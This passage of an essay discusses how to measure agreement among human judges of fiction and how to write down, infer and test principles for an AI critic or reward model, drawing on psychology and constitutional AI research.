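If two judges agree on 68 per cent of pairs (A = 0.68), each gives the shared verdict 80 per cent of the time (p = 0.8), since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A perfect critic, one that always gave the shared verdict, would therefore match a single judge only 80 per cent of the time. A critic as reliable as one judge would match another judge 68 per cent of the time. A critic that matched a judge 75 per cent of the time would be giving the shared verdict on about 92 per cent of pairs, even though it would appear to be wrong on a quarter of them.

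Comparing the critic with the majority of three judges, rather than with a single judge, raises the highest agreement rate the critic could reach, because the majority misses the shared verdict less often.

| Two judges agree | Kappa (E = 0.5) | Ceiling against one judge | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 66% | 73% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% | 81% |
| 68% | 0.36 | 80% | 90% |
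| 75% | 0.50 | 85% | 94% |
| 82% | 0.64 | 90% | 97% |

Lee and colleagues used human agreement of 73 to 77 per cent as their benchmark, which by the same arithmetic implies a ceiling of 84 to 87 per cent. Their best critic could agree with people as often as people agreed with one another and still have room to improve.

### When the ceiling is wrong

The formula treats every pair as equally hard. If instead 36 pairs in 100 are obvious to everyone and judges choose at random on the other 64, agreement is still 68 per cent (36 plus half of 64). But even a perfect critic would then match a single judge only 68 per cent of the time, because it can't predict random choices. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs puts the ceiling between A and the p that the formula gives, so 68 per cent agreement implies a ceiling between 68 and 80 per cent. Asking ten or more judges about a few dozen of the pairs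 would narrow this range by showing whether the votes cluster around an even split.

The formula also assumes a single shared verdict. If 80 per cent of editors always prefer the more restrained opening and 20 per cent always prefer the lusher one, two editors picked at random will agree 68 per cent of the time, as before, even though none of them has made a mistake. A majority label would overrule the smaller group. The developer can detect this by calculating agreement for each pair of judges. If the disagreement comes from random error, the figures will all be similar, but if there are two camps, some pairs will agree almost always and others hardly ever.

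The judges' errors may not be independent either. If all three lean towards longer outputs, they will agree more often than their shared sense of good storytelling would explain, and a critic could approach the ceiling by counting words. A useful check is how often a crude rule such as "pick the longer one" matches the majority. If it matches about as often as a fourth judge would, the panel's agreement may be weak evidence that the judges recognise the same qualities in a story.

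When agreement is poor, some developers will want to keep only the unanimous pairs. This works well when p is 0.8, because about 98 per cent of unanimous verdicts are then the shared one. But judges who are guessing will also be unanimous on a quarter of pairs. Developers can distinguish the two cases by showing the unanimous pairs to a new judge, who will agree only half the time if the unanimity was luck.

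### Experts who agree without criteria

The consensual assessment technique is the best evidence that people can share a standard without stating it. Amabile defines work as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Jeffries (2012) points out in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that this removes the need for explicit criteria, and that the judges may not know why they agree.

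Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, tried the technique on ordinary school writing. They used 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems that American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) had written for many different assignments. Thirteen judges scored every piece for creativity from 1 to 6. Five were writers or editors, four taught creative writing and four were psychologists. The judges worked by post and did not discuss the scores until everyone had finished. In an earlier study, Baer had told judges that what creativity meant to them could "remain a mystery".

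Reliability, measured by a statistic called coefficient alpha, was 0.94 for the stories, 0.96 for the narratives and 0.87 for the poems. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.70. But these figures describe the average of thirteen people's scores, which is much steadier than any one person's. Hennessey and colleagues give the formula that connects the two, where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between two of them:

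reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Baer and colleagues' results imply a correlation between two judges, r, of roughly 0.55 for stories, 0.63 for narratives and 0.34 for poems. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two judges put two randomly chosen pieces in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This gives 68 per cent for stories, 72 for narratives and 61 for poems. So a reliability of 0.94 goes with about the level of agreement in the worked example above, which is far from unanimous.

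As a more conservative check, Baer and colleagues also drew three pairs of judges at random for each kind of writing and found average correlations of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66. These are higher than the alphas imply, particularly for poems, probably because the pairs drawn happened to agree more than most. The researchers partly attribute the high reliability to the unusually wide range of quality in a national sample. Two editors comparing the openings about Marta would have a harder task, because both openings are competent.

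Even so, the judges agreed well above chance without being given a standard. That is enough to justify trying to write the standard down, or training a reward model if that fails.

### Inspectors who disagree under one code

A written standard doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2014 the health department for Seattle and King County began working with the law professor Daniel Ho to find out how consistently its restaurant inspectors applied the food code. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes the trial, which randomly assigned half the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a colleague, each filling in a separate form. The two forms disagreed 60 per cent of the time, even though both inspectors had seen the same conditions.

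Ho and Elias (2019) explain in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that this figure is the share of inspections in which the two inspectors cited major code items differently, often while agreeing about the risks. Two inspectors who agreed 97 per cent of the time on each of thirty items would still differ on at least one item on about 60 per cent of forms. A developer who has judges fill in a rubric should therefore measure agreement on each item as well as on the final choice.

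Still, the inspectors clearly read the same words differently. Ho cites a rule that foods need "adequate spacing" to prevent contamination, which leaves the inspector to decide the distance. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched someone make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. The inspectors were more consistent about critical violations, those most directly linked to illness.

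At weekly meetings, the group discussed the items that had caused most trouble and judged photographs from the field. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both halves of the trial had done alone. Peer review led inspectors to cite 17 to 19 per cent more violations. Differences between inspectors appeared to shrink, because those who had been reluctant to cite violations began citing more, though Ho and Elias say that substantial differences remained. The trial shows greater consistency, which isn't the same as accuracy, because discussion can also lead a group to agree on a mistake.

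Low agreement on the first attempt is therefore a poor reason to abandon a task. Judges may not confer in consensual assessment, but the inspectors improved by conferring. A developer can use both methods in turn. Judges first choose alone, then discuss the pairs they disagreed on, and then choose alone again on new pairs, because they may remember what the group decided about the old ones. If agreement is still near 50 per cent, the developer should personalise the outputs or leave the choice to people.

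### Agreement among the wrong people

A large panel's ratings can be reliable overall even when its individual members agree only weakly, which can mislead developers who pool experts with lay readers to get a larger panel at lower cost. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten published poets and 106 college students rated 205 very short science-fiction poems. The students' reliability was 0.935, against 0.832 for the poets, but it fell to 0.575 when scaled down to ten raters. By the same conversion as before, two poets would put a random pair of poems in the same order about 61 per cent of the time, and two students about 54 per cent.

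The two groups' average ratings correlated at only about 0.21. Pooling everyone's scores would have produced a very stable average that almost entirely reflected the students' ratings and had little to do with the poets' standard. The same division appears in prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers with postgraduate training in creative writing agreed with one another on writing quality at a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. A developer should report each group separately and choose between them openly.

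Lay judges can sometimes learn the experts' standard from examples. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which people without expertise saw 16 drawings with the experts' scores, then rated a second set. Their ratings correlated at 0.91 with the experts' ratings. Using lay judges trained this way could save money once experts have shown that they agree. But agreement among the trained judges isn't separate evidence of a shared standard, because they learned the standard from the experts' scores.

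A panel of experts can also agree because its members follow the same fashion or share a prejudice. Consensual assessment has no protection against this, since it treats agreement among suitable judges as proof that the measure is valid. Hennessey and colleagues accept that all judgements of creativity are "bounded by time and place". They also warn that two supervisors may give an employee similar ratings because both have the same bias. In one study, teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea judged work by children from their own country only. The teachers within each country agreed closely, but this doesn't show that the four groups share a standard.

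A developer can test how widely a panel's standard is shared by giving the same pairs to a second panel with a different background, such as editors from another magazine or generation. If members agree within each panel but the two panels disagree, each panel has a real standard, but it is specific to that group. The developer may still want to train on one of these standards, and should then say whose it is and expect to collect new judgements as tastes change.

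### Answers made up when asked

People will usually give an answer when asked, even if they had no view beforehand. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic sums up two decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering. Two ways of asking that should be equivalent can therefore produce different answers. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

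The problem also affects data for training AI. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had scored the same or similar material more than once in two public datasets. In one, a person gave the same exchange, in which the user types "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

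These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated content as less harmful by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of this could be an artefact of the scale, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to vary. Scores out of 100 probably also drift more than choices between two outputs, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality rest on stable preferences. Preferences between two competent stories are less likely to be stable, because the difference in quality is less clear.

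Showing each judge some of the pairs again after a week or more, with left and right reversed, tests whether her choices are consistent. A judge who agrees with her earlier choices 95 per cent of the time, but with her colleagues only 55 per cent, has a settled taste of her own, which suits personalisation. If she agrees with her earlier choices only about half the time, she has little stable preference to personalise for.

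Showing judges the same pair twice won't reveal that one of them is consistently answering a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Editors could take "better told" to mean clearer or more surprising. Before concluding that the editors' tastes differ, the developer has to ask them what they took the question to mean, and reword it if their answers differ.

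### Choices people made for real

All these methods rely on choices that judges make for a study. The alternative is to use choices that people have already made for their own purposes. Spangher and colleagues call these found judgements, as opposed to elicited ones. Their dataset includes editors' acceptances and rejections, prizes and other selections from a larger pool, and readers' votes. Such records are plentiful. They are also less likely to contain opinions invented for a researcher, because the people who made the decisions had reasons to care about them.

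Found judgements such as votes, citations and prizes also reflect much besides quality. A story may collect votes because of when its author posted it, and a magazine may reject a good one because it ran something similar last month. When Spangher and colleagues controlled for such influences on votes for Reddit stories, their trained model's score fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The score is the chance that the model ranks a more successful story above a less successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Different kinds of found judgement can also reward different things. For academic papers, the criteria that predicted citations and those that predicted prizes had a rank correlation of only 0.47, so a developer who wants to know which paper matters more has to decide whether to rely on citations or prizes.

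Found records rarely include several independent verdicts on the same item, so they usually can't be used to measure agreement. They are more useful as a check on the panel. A developer could show the editors pairs of anonymised submissions, one that a magazine accepted and one that it rejected. If the editors agree with one another on 68 per cent of the pairs but with the magazine on only 52 per cent, the magazine was probably deciding on other grounds, and its archive would be a poor source of training pairs for the editors' standard.

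## Getting the standard into words

Once a panel of editors has shown that it shares a standard, someone has to try to write that standard down. If a critic does badly with the resulting constitution, the score won't show whether the standard is tacit or the constitution is poor. A developer should therefore make a serious attempt before giving up on written principles. Developers can get candidate principles by asking experts for their criteria, interviewing them about particular decisions, or having a language model infer criteria from their choices. These methods go wrong in different ways, so it is worth using all of them.

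### Asking experts for their criteria

If asked, an editor can list her criteria in an afternoon. Some of them will be right, especially those that name faults that rule a story out. Sibley thought people could state such faults even in matters of taste. But people are often wrong about what influenced their own judgements.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

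In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother washing her baby accidentally lets her drown. Some students read the whole scene, and others read it without a description of the messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. Cutting these passages made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, with averages less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who saw the passages only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effects that the other readers reported.

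Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe the causes of their own judgements. They pick a plausible cause, and are right when it happens to be the real one. An editor's list of criteria may therefore contain much of what editors commonly believe about good prose. A critic has probably already learned those beliefs from books about writing, in which case the list would change few of its verdicts.

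These experiments tested students and shoppers, though, and an expert may know her own judgement better. Nisbett and Wilson also admit choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter were no better than their subjects'. An expert's stated criteria are still useful as hypotheses to test against choices she has already made.

### Choices before reasons

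Giving reasons can also change the judgement itself. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams that food experts had already rated. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts. In a teaching video about the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel say the average correlation between each student's ratings and the experts' was nearly 0.6 for students who gave no reasons. The average for students who gave reasons was below 0.2 and not significantly different from zero.

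Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found something similar in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, when they let students choose a poster to take home. Of the 21 students who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 chose a Monet or a Van Gogh. Of the 22 who had, only 14 did, and the other eight took a cartoon or a photograph of a cat. About three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choices. Wilson and colleagues think people notice whatever is easiest to put into words, such as a haystack being a dull subject, and then adjust their opinion to match.

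In their second experiment, Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about nine psychology courses and asked some of them to rate how each piece of information affected their interest. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, the rating task moved students further from expert opinion than writing down reasons did. The experts were students who had already taken the courses. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating many attributes makes the alternatives seem more alike. A developer who has editors fill in a rubric before choosing a story may therefore get worse preference pairs than one who just asks which story is better.

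Experts may be less vulnerable. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew a lot about politics kept their views after analysing their reasons, while less knowledgeable people changed theirs. Recording the editor's choice before asking for her reasons is still a worthwhile precaution, since it takes no extra work. If she changes her mind while explaining, it is worth keeping both verdicts.

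Reasons that people give after choosing can still be invented. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), researchers had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the samples, and asked them to taste their choice again and explain it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred the product they had just turned down. A reason therefore has to be tested on pairs other than the one that prompted it.

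### Interviewing experts about particular decisions

Interviews about specific cases can recover steps that experts leave out because they find them obvious. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) lists several methods that engineers used in the 1980s and 1990s to build expert systems, programs that ran on hand-written rules. These include think-aloud sessions, in which the expert talks while working, and the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes the expert back through a past decision.

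For the two openings about Marta, an interviewer could ask the editor which sentence decided her preference and then change it. For example, the interviewer could remove the detail that Marta's father had shown her how to open the door, and see whether the editor still prefers the opening with the stuck key. The interviewer should show her the altered version rather than ask her to imagine it, because the students who had to imagine the effect of Updike's missing passages guessed wrong. If her preference changes, the interviewer has found a feature that matters in this story and has a new preference pair that differs in only one respect. The editor also answers with a judgement, which is what she is good at.

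Zou and Xu tested a method of this kind on themselves. Zou questioned Xu, the fiction expert, aloud, and they compared 20 pieces of reasoning from these conversations with 20 that Xu had written alone. Three AI models rated the conversational reasoning much more natural (4.80 against 1.30), as we would expect of transcribed speech. The conversations had no statistically significant advantage in completeness or in considering alternatives, and the solo writing contained more information for its length. Zou and Xu didn't test whether either kind of material helped a critic to judge stories, so their results give a reason to try interviews but only weak evidence that they work.

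The interviewer also has to decide how to record what the expert says. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) describe an early scheme that divided the quality of fiction into six dimensions, each dimension into two or three parts, and some of those parts again. Annotators had to score each decision in a story on every branch of this tree. Zou and Xu found that a verdict such as "this paragraph does not work as a whole" belonged to no single branch, and assigning it to one distorted it. They abandoned the tree and recorded the expert's whole reasoning instead, which typically ran from a first judgement through a complication to a final choice. They attribute the failure to asking for a separate report on each dimension, and think a list of three dimensions would have failed too. They give no figures for the failure, but it is consistent with the finding that students chose courses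 less well after rating everything.

Zou and Xu's evidence for the replacement is thin. They trained a small language model on about 100 pieces of reasoning and tested it on 20 pairs of options for what should happen in a story. The model came to favour the better option more strongly, while 20 factual pairs showed no such change. But the one-sided p-value was 0.041, at a checkpoint they picked from seven partly because of its p-value. Five of the other six missed the usual threshold of 0.05. They did not evaluate any stories the model wrote or compare it with a model trained on scores from the tree.

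Zou and Xu also left out judgements such as "this sentence doesn't read right", because they thought nobody could turn them into reusable reasoning. Those may be the judgements that separate two competent openings. Still, a developer can put recorded reasoning into a constitution as worked cases.

### Inferring principles from choices

Inverse Constitutional AI starts from the judges' choices and works back to principles that would explain them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, define the task as finding the constitution c that does the following:

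maximise agreement(J, M(c)), with at most n principles in c

J stands for the judges' choices, M(c) stands for the choices a critic M makes given c, and agreement means the raw agreement between J and M(c). The procedure has five steps.

1. Generate. A language model sees one preference pair, including the judges' choice, and proposes principles that would explain it. This is repeated for every pair, using two differently worded prompts.
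2. Group. Software converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts similar principles into clusters.
3. Thin out. One principle, picked at random, survives from each cluster.
4. Test. The critic applies each surviving principle to every pair and votes for the first output, the second output or "not relevant".
5. Filter. Principles that don't help are dropped, along with any that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. The rest are ranked by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top n become the constitution.

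Suppose a developer runs this on 200 pairs of story openings. "Prefer openings in which a character does something" gets 70 pairs right and 50 wrong, so it scores 20 and is probably kept. "Prefer spare prose" gets 45 right and 43 wrong, so it scores 2 and is probably dropped, even if spareness mattered to the editors in all 88 of those pairs. Asking the model for conditional principles, such as "prefer spare prose when the narrator is hiding something", would help. A principle that is relevant to only 12 pairs is also dropped, even if it is right about all of them, because 6 per cent of the pairs is below the threshold. Unless the developer lowers the threshold, the method is likely to lose experts' knowledge of rare cases, like the chick sexers' knowledge of rare types.

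Findeis and colleagues tried the procedure on a public dataset in which four people had judged each of 648 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, derived a constitution from 65 pairs, and a critic then used it to judge 65 others. The critic agreed with people about as often as it did without a constitution, presumably because its judgements already reflected these common preferences. The researchers then reversed all the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o now agreed with 27 per cent of the labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

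An inferred constitution can therefore get a critic to make choices it wouldn't otherwise make. But reversed labels are an easy case, because a few principles that favour bad answers cover most of them. An editor's taste probably differs from a critic's in smaller and less regular ways. The result on the ordinary labels also shows why a developer should run the critic on the same pairs without a constitution.

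A set of choices can also fit several explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who complains of having "a flurk in my glooben". Two replies ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. A model might infer that people like detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English.

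Bell and colleagues therefore give the language model the annotators' written reasons and score the resulting principles by how well they predict choices. People preferred the finished constitution to one from Inverse Constitutional AI. But the constitution also drew on people's general statements about how AI should behave, so the written reasons may not fully explain that preference. People can also like a constitution that doesn't predict experts' choices any better. Written reasons are useful for suggesting principles, as long as the preference pairs are used to choose which ones to keep.

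### Interviews against inference in maths tutoring

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance from interviews with guidance inferred by a model. It used real conversations between maths tutors and children in the first five grades of school. Each ended with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and built a framework with three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a menu of options, such as providing a hint or motivating the student.

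Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. A typical result had eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and end with encouragement. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write guidance without seeing any conversations, and write guidance based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

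In one experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. In another, people who had never tutored maths each studied one kind of guidance and replied to five mistakes, with 85 to 99 people per condition. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also for sounding human in the first experiment.

| Guidance | Model's gain over no guidance | Novices' gap behind experts |
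|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o with conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o with conversations, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The guidance inferred from conversations beat the interview framework by 0.25 points for the model and 0.52 for the novices, both statistically significant differences. Most of the gain was in caring, and usefulness did not differ significantly in either experiment. With the inferred guidance, novices opened about 60 per cent of their replies with something like "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent with the guidance GPT-4o wrote without conversations. The experts had this habit in their replies too, but the interview framework listed encouragement as only one of many options.

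The scoring is the main weakness, because GPT-4o scored both experiments and also wrote the inferred guidance and the first experiment's replies. Scores from another company's model, Grok, showed the same pattern, and rerunning the whole first experiment with two newer Claude models gave broadly similar results. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of 40 replies. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's overall, but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality that matters most for learning.

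The experts' own replies scored 0.68 points lower than those GPT-4o wrote with the inferred guidance. The scores must therefore reward something besides doing what experts do, and explicit encouragement is a likely candidate. Cho and colleagues didn't test whether the guidance helps a critic pick the outputs that experts would pick, which is what a constitution needs to do.

The experiment also does not show that interviews are a poor method in general. The framework lists options without explaining when to choose each one, and this format may have made it less effective. If an interviewer had shown the tutors a novice's reply beside an expert's, they might well have learned that experts acknowledge the effort first. Even two sets of generic teaching tips from university websites scored about as well overall as the inferred guidance, which scored clearly higher only on usefulness.

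Tutoring is probably easier to describe than literary taste. Cho and colleagues call tutors' behaviour relatively observable and structured, and leave creative professions to future research. Anyone can follow an instruction to praise the attempt, but not everyone can follow "prefer details that imply a history". But how well the method works also depends on the model. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the interview framework did better than the inferred guidance, which did no better than having no guidance. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so inference may now work better than it did in the study.

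### Combining the methods and deciding when to stop

A developer can pool the principles from all these sources, because each is tested the same way, by whether it helps the critic agree with the judges on held-out pairs. The developer should set aside two groups of these pairs, one for comparing drafts of the constitution and one to use only once, for the final figure. Each draft should be compared with using no constitution and, given how well the generic teaching tips did, with using a page of ordinary writing advice. If the editors' principles do no better than that page, they have added little to common knowledge.

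A small gain in agreement can be due to luck. Suppose a new principle changes the critic's verdict on 40 of 400 pairs, correcting 26 and making 14 wrong. Agreement rises by three percentage points. If the principle were worthless, each change would be as likely to make a verdict wrong as to correct it, and a result at least this good would occur about 4 times in 100. If ten worthless principles were tried, the chance that at least one would look this good is about one in three. Testing on the second group of pairs helps avoid mistaking such luck for progress.

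It is time to stop when several rounds of new principles, from more than one source, no longer raise agreement on held-out pairs. By then, collecting more examples may not help either. Cho and colleagues found that guidance based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, but that adding conversations beyond a certain point brought no steady improvement. Findeis and colleagues repeated their test on reversed labels with 324 training pairs instead of 65, and agreement was 61 per cent, no better than before.

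Before stopping the search, the developer should show the editors the pairs from the first group that the critic still gets wrong. Those pairs can then no longer serve as a test, so any principle the editors suggest needs testing on new ones. If it works on the new pairs, the search should continue. If the editors keep suggesting features that fail on new pairs, they are probably giving plausible reasons rather than the ones behind their choices.

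The judges' own disagreements limit how closely a critic can match them, so a plateau matters more the further it falls below that ceiling. If the ceiling is 80 per cent and the critic levels off at 78, there is little left to write down. If it levels off at 65, the gap may come from criteria that nobody has found, or from the critic applying the same principles differently depending on how it is asked.

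## Checking that the critic follows the principles

A critic can agree with the editors on held-out pairs without using the constitution, and it can do badly with a good constitution because it interprets the wording differently from the editors. A developer has to find out how much the critic's choices depend on the constitution before attributing either result to it.

### Principles that name a quality

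A principle can name a quality that the critic must recognise for itself, as in "Choose the more moving opening", or describe how to recognise it, as in "Choose the opening in which the character's feeling shows in something she does". Most principles do some of both. Even with the second example, the critic still has to recognise that a character called Marta shows a feeling when she enters her father's house without switching on the lights.

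A principle that only names a quality can still work if the critic learned to recognise that quality in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this on harmlessness in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wanted to discourage a model from stating traits such as a desire for power or survival. They wrote four principles for each of five traits, had a critic label pairs of outputs, and trained a reward model on the labels. The critic then relabelled the same pairs using one general idea, doing what is best for humanity, with the wording drawn at random from nine versions each time. Under one version, the critic had to choose the response that someone "who deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

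Each test question for the reward models had one harmless and one risky answer. For some traits, the general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones. It worked poorly for a model's insistence on its own identity, where the reward model favoured the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. The general principle seemed to work only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. This result is weak evidence about how large a critic needs to be, because reward models of every size learned from the same critic's labels.

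Kundu and colleagues point out that a very short constitution has the drawback of leaving important questions of value to an opaque model. A very short constitution for judging fiction does the same, so a developer who changes the critic has to test the constitution again.

A model that writes dull stories isn't necessarily a poor critic of them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares how open models at successive stages of training choose between very short stories by models from another family. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their choices towards predictable writing.

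### Why a list of principles isn't yet a decision rule

Suppose a constitution has three principles: prefer an opening in which the character acts, prefer one that raises a question, and prefer one that shows grief through something ordinary. In opening A, Marta puts her shoulder to a stuck door, so the first principle favours A. In opening B, someone has taken in the bins and the reader doesn't know who. This raises a question, and bins are ordinary, so the other two principles favour B. A critic that counts the principles favouring each opening would choose B, but one that puts action first would choose A, and both could be following the constitution faithfully.

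Bai and colleagues avoided having to combine principles by drawing one for each comparison, which over many pairs gives every principle the same weight. A critic that reads a whole document has to combine them, and nobody can see how it does so. If it outputs only a probability, it also gives no reasons for its judgement. Caputo observes that judges also have to choose when precedents support several readings of the law, but that they then give reasons for their choice.

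*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles. As in Inverse Constitutional AI, a discoverer proposes principles and an annotator votes on each pair under each principle. An executor turns the principles into a final verdict. The executor is easy to overlook because a critic with a constitution usually does both the annotator's job and the executor's.

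They ran the whole process on three datasets of general chatbot preferences with six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. They then kept the principles fixed and changed the executor. The table gives the average percentage of people's choices that each executor reproduced on held-out pairs.

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A critic reads the whole list | 64.5 | 65.5 |
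| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| One decision tree fitted to the votes | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| Many small trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 |

With the original principles, the critic and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4 per cent of pairs. Their accuracy differed by less than four points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the disagreement. It follows that the critic was right in about 57 per cent of the pairs on which they disagreed. Training on the two sets of labels would therefore produce noticeably different reward models, and neither set would be clearly wrong about the constitution.

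Writing the constitution as a flowchart that checks one principle at a time would remove the ambiguity, but the flowchart can become too long to use. Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart reproducing a majority vote of d principles, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints. For 29 principles that is 16,384, whereas a plain order of priority needs only 59. If editors weigh many small considerations, telling the critic to count them is much easier. The simple vote did about as well as the many small trees, which fits Dawes's finding that equal weights are hard to improve on.

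The annotators disagreed too. Two different models agreed 82.8 per cent of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair. When both marked it as applicable, they agreed on which output it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time. Much of this disagreement was inconsistency within each model, since a single model run twice favoured the same output in only 80.5 per cent of such cases. The gap of about eight points between the last two figures suggests that different models also interpret the same principle differently.

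The refined principles came from a procedure that drops weak candidates early and rewrites middling ones using pairs where they succeed and pairs where they fail. A typical original principle favours the response that "uses bullet points for clarity". Many refined ones contain an exception, such as favouring concrete detail except when the user asked for brevity. Refinement raised agreement between the critic and the majority vote to 78.4 per cent, but agreement between models on votes rose only to 73.0 per cent. The critic's accuracy rose by one point, well within the margin of error.

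Two constitutions can be similarly accurate but explain people's choices differently. On one dataset, DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting elaboration and giving practical advice. Critics using these principles reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of people's choices, respectively.

These results are for ordinary chatbot answers, and might be better or worse for stories. But with little effort, a developer can have a critic vote on each principle separately, count the votes, and compare the result with the verdict it gives after reading the whole constitution. The pairs on which the two differ show where the developer needs to specify in the constitution which principle takes priority, or when one doesn't apply.

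### Five versions of the same test

The main check is to give one critic the same held-out pairs five times, changing only the text that comes with them.

- No principles. The critic sees the prompt and the two outputs, and chooses the better one.
- Irrelevant principles of the same length, such as criteria for a good recipe. Any gain here comes from having a longer or more formal prompt.
- The real principles.
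- The real principles reversed, so that each one favours what it used to oppose.
- A few judged examples in place of principles. These are preference pairs with the editors' choices, and none of them may appear among the test pairs.

Testing the critic without the principles matters because written criteria often change its verdicts little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rank answers to doctors' clinical questions. Adding five written criteria left the verdict unchanged on 91.5 per cent of pairs, and most of the changes involved answers close in quality. Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgements, so the criteria may have made the rankings better or worse. In other cases criteria help a great deal. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026)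 reports that a checklist raised agreement between DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators on generated content from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.79.

Critics given irrelevant principles can match human ratings surprisingly well. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) compared rubrics with clarified wording to a control that used random clauses. On news summaries, the clarified rubric made critics agree more with one another but didn't detectably improve their agreement with experts, and the control matched human ratings slightly better than the clarified rubric did. Greater agreement among critics is therefore poor evidence that they have moved closer to the experts.

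The result also depends on which judged examples the critic sees. *SeenRef* (2026) describes a test in which critics read three texts by an author and then chose between an imitation of that author and an imitation of someone else. Claude 5.5 models picked the right imitation 75.4 per cent of the time when the three texts came from the imitator's training data, and 63.4 per cent when they were other texts by the same author. GPT-6.1 Sol showed a similar drop, from 85.9 to 70.7 per cent. A developer should repeat this version of the test with several sets of examples and report the spread of results.

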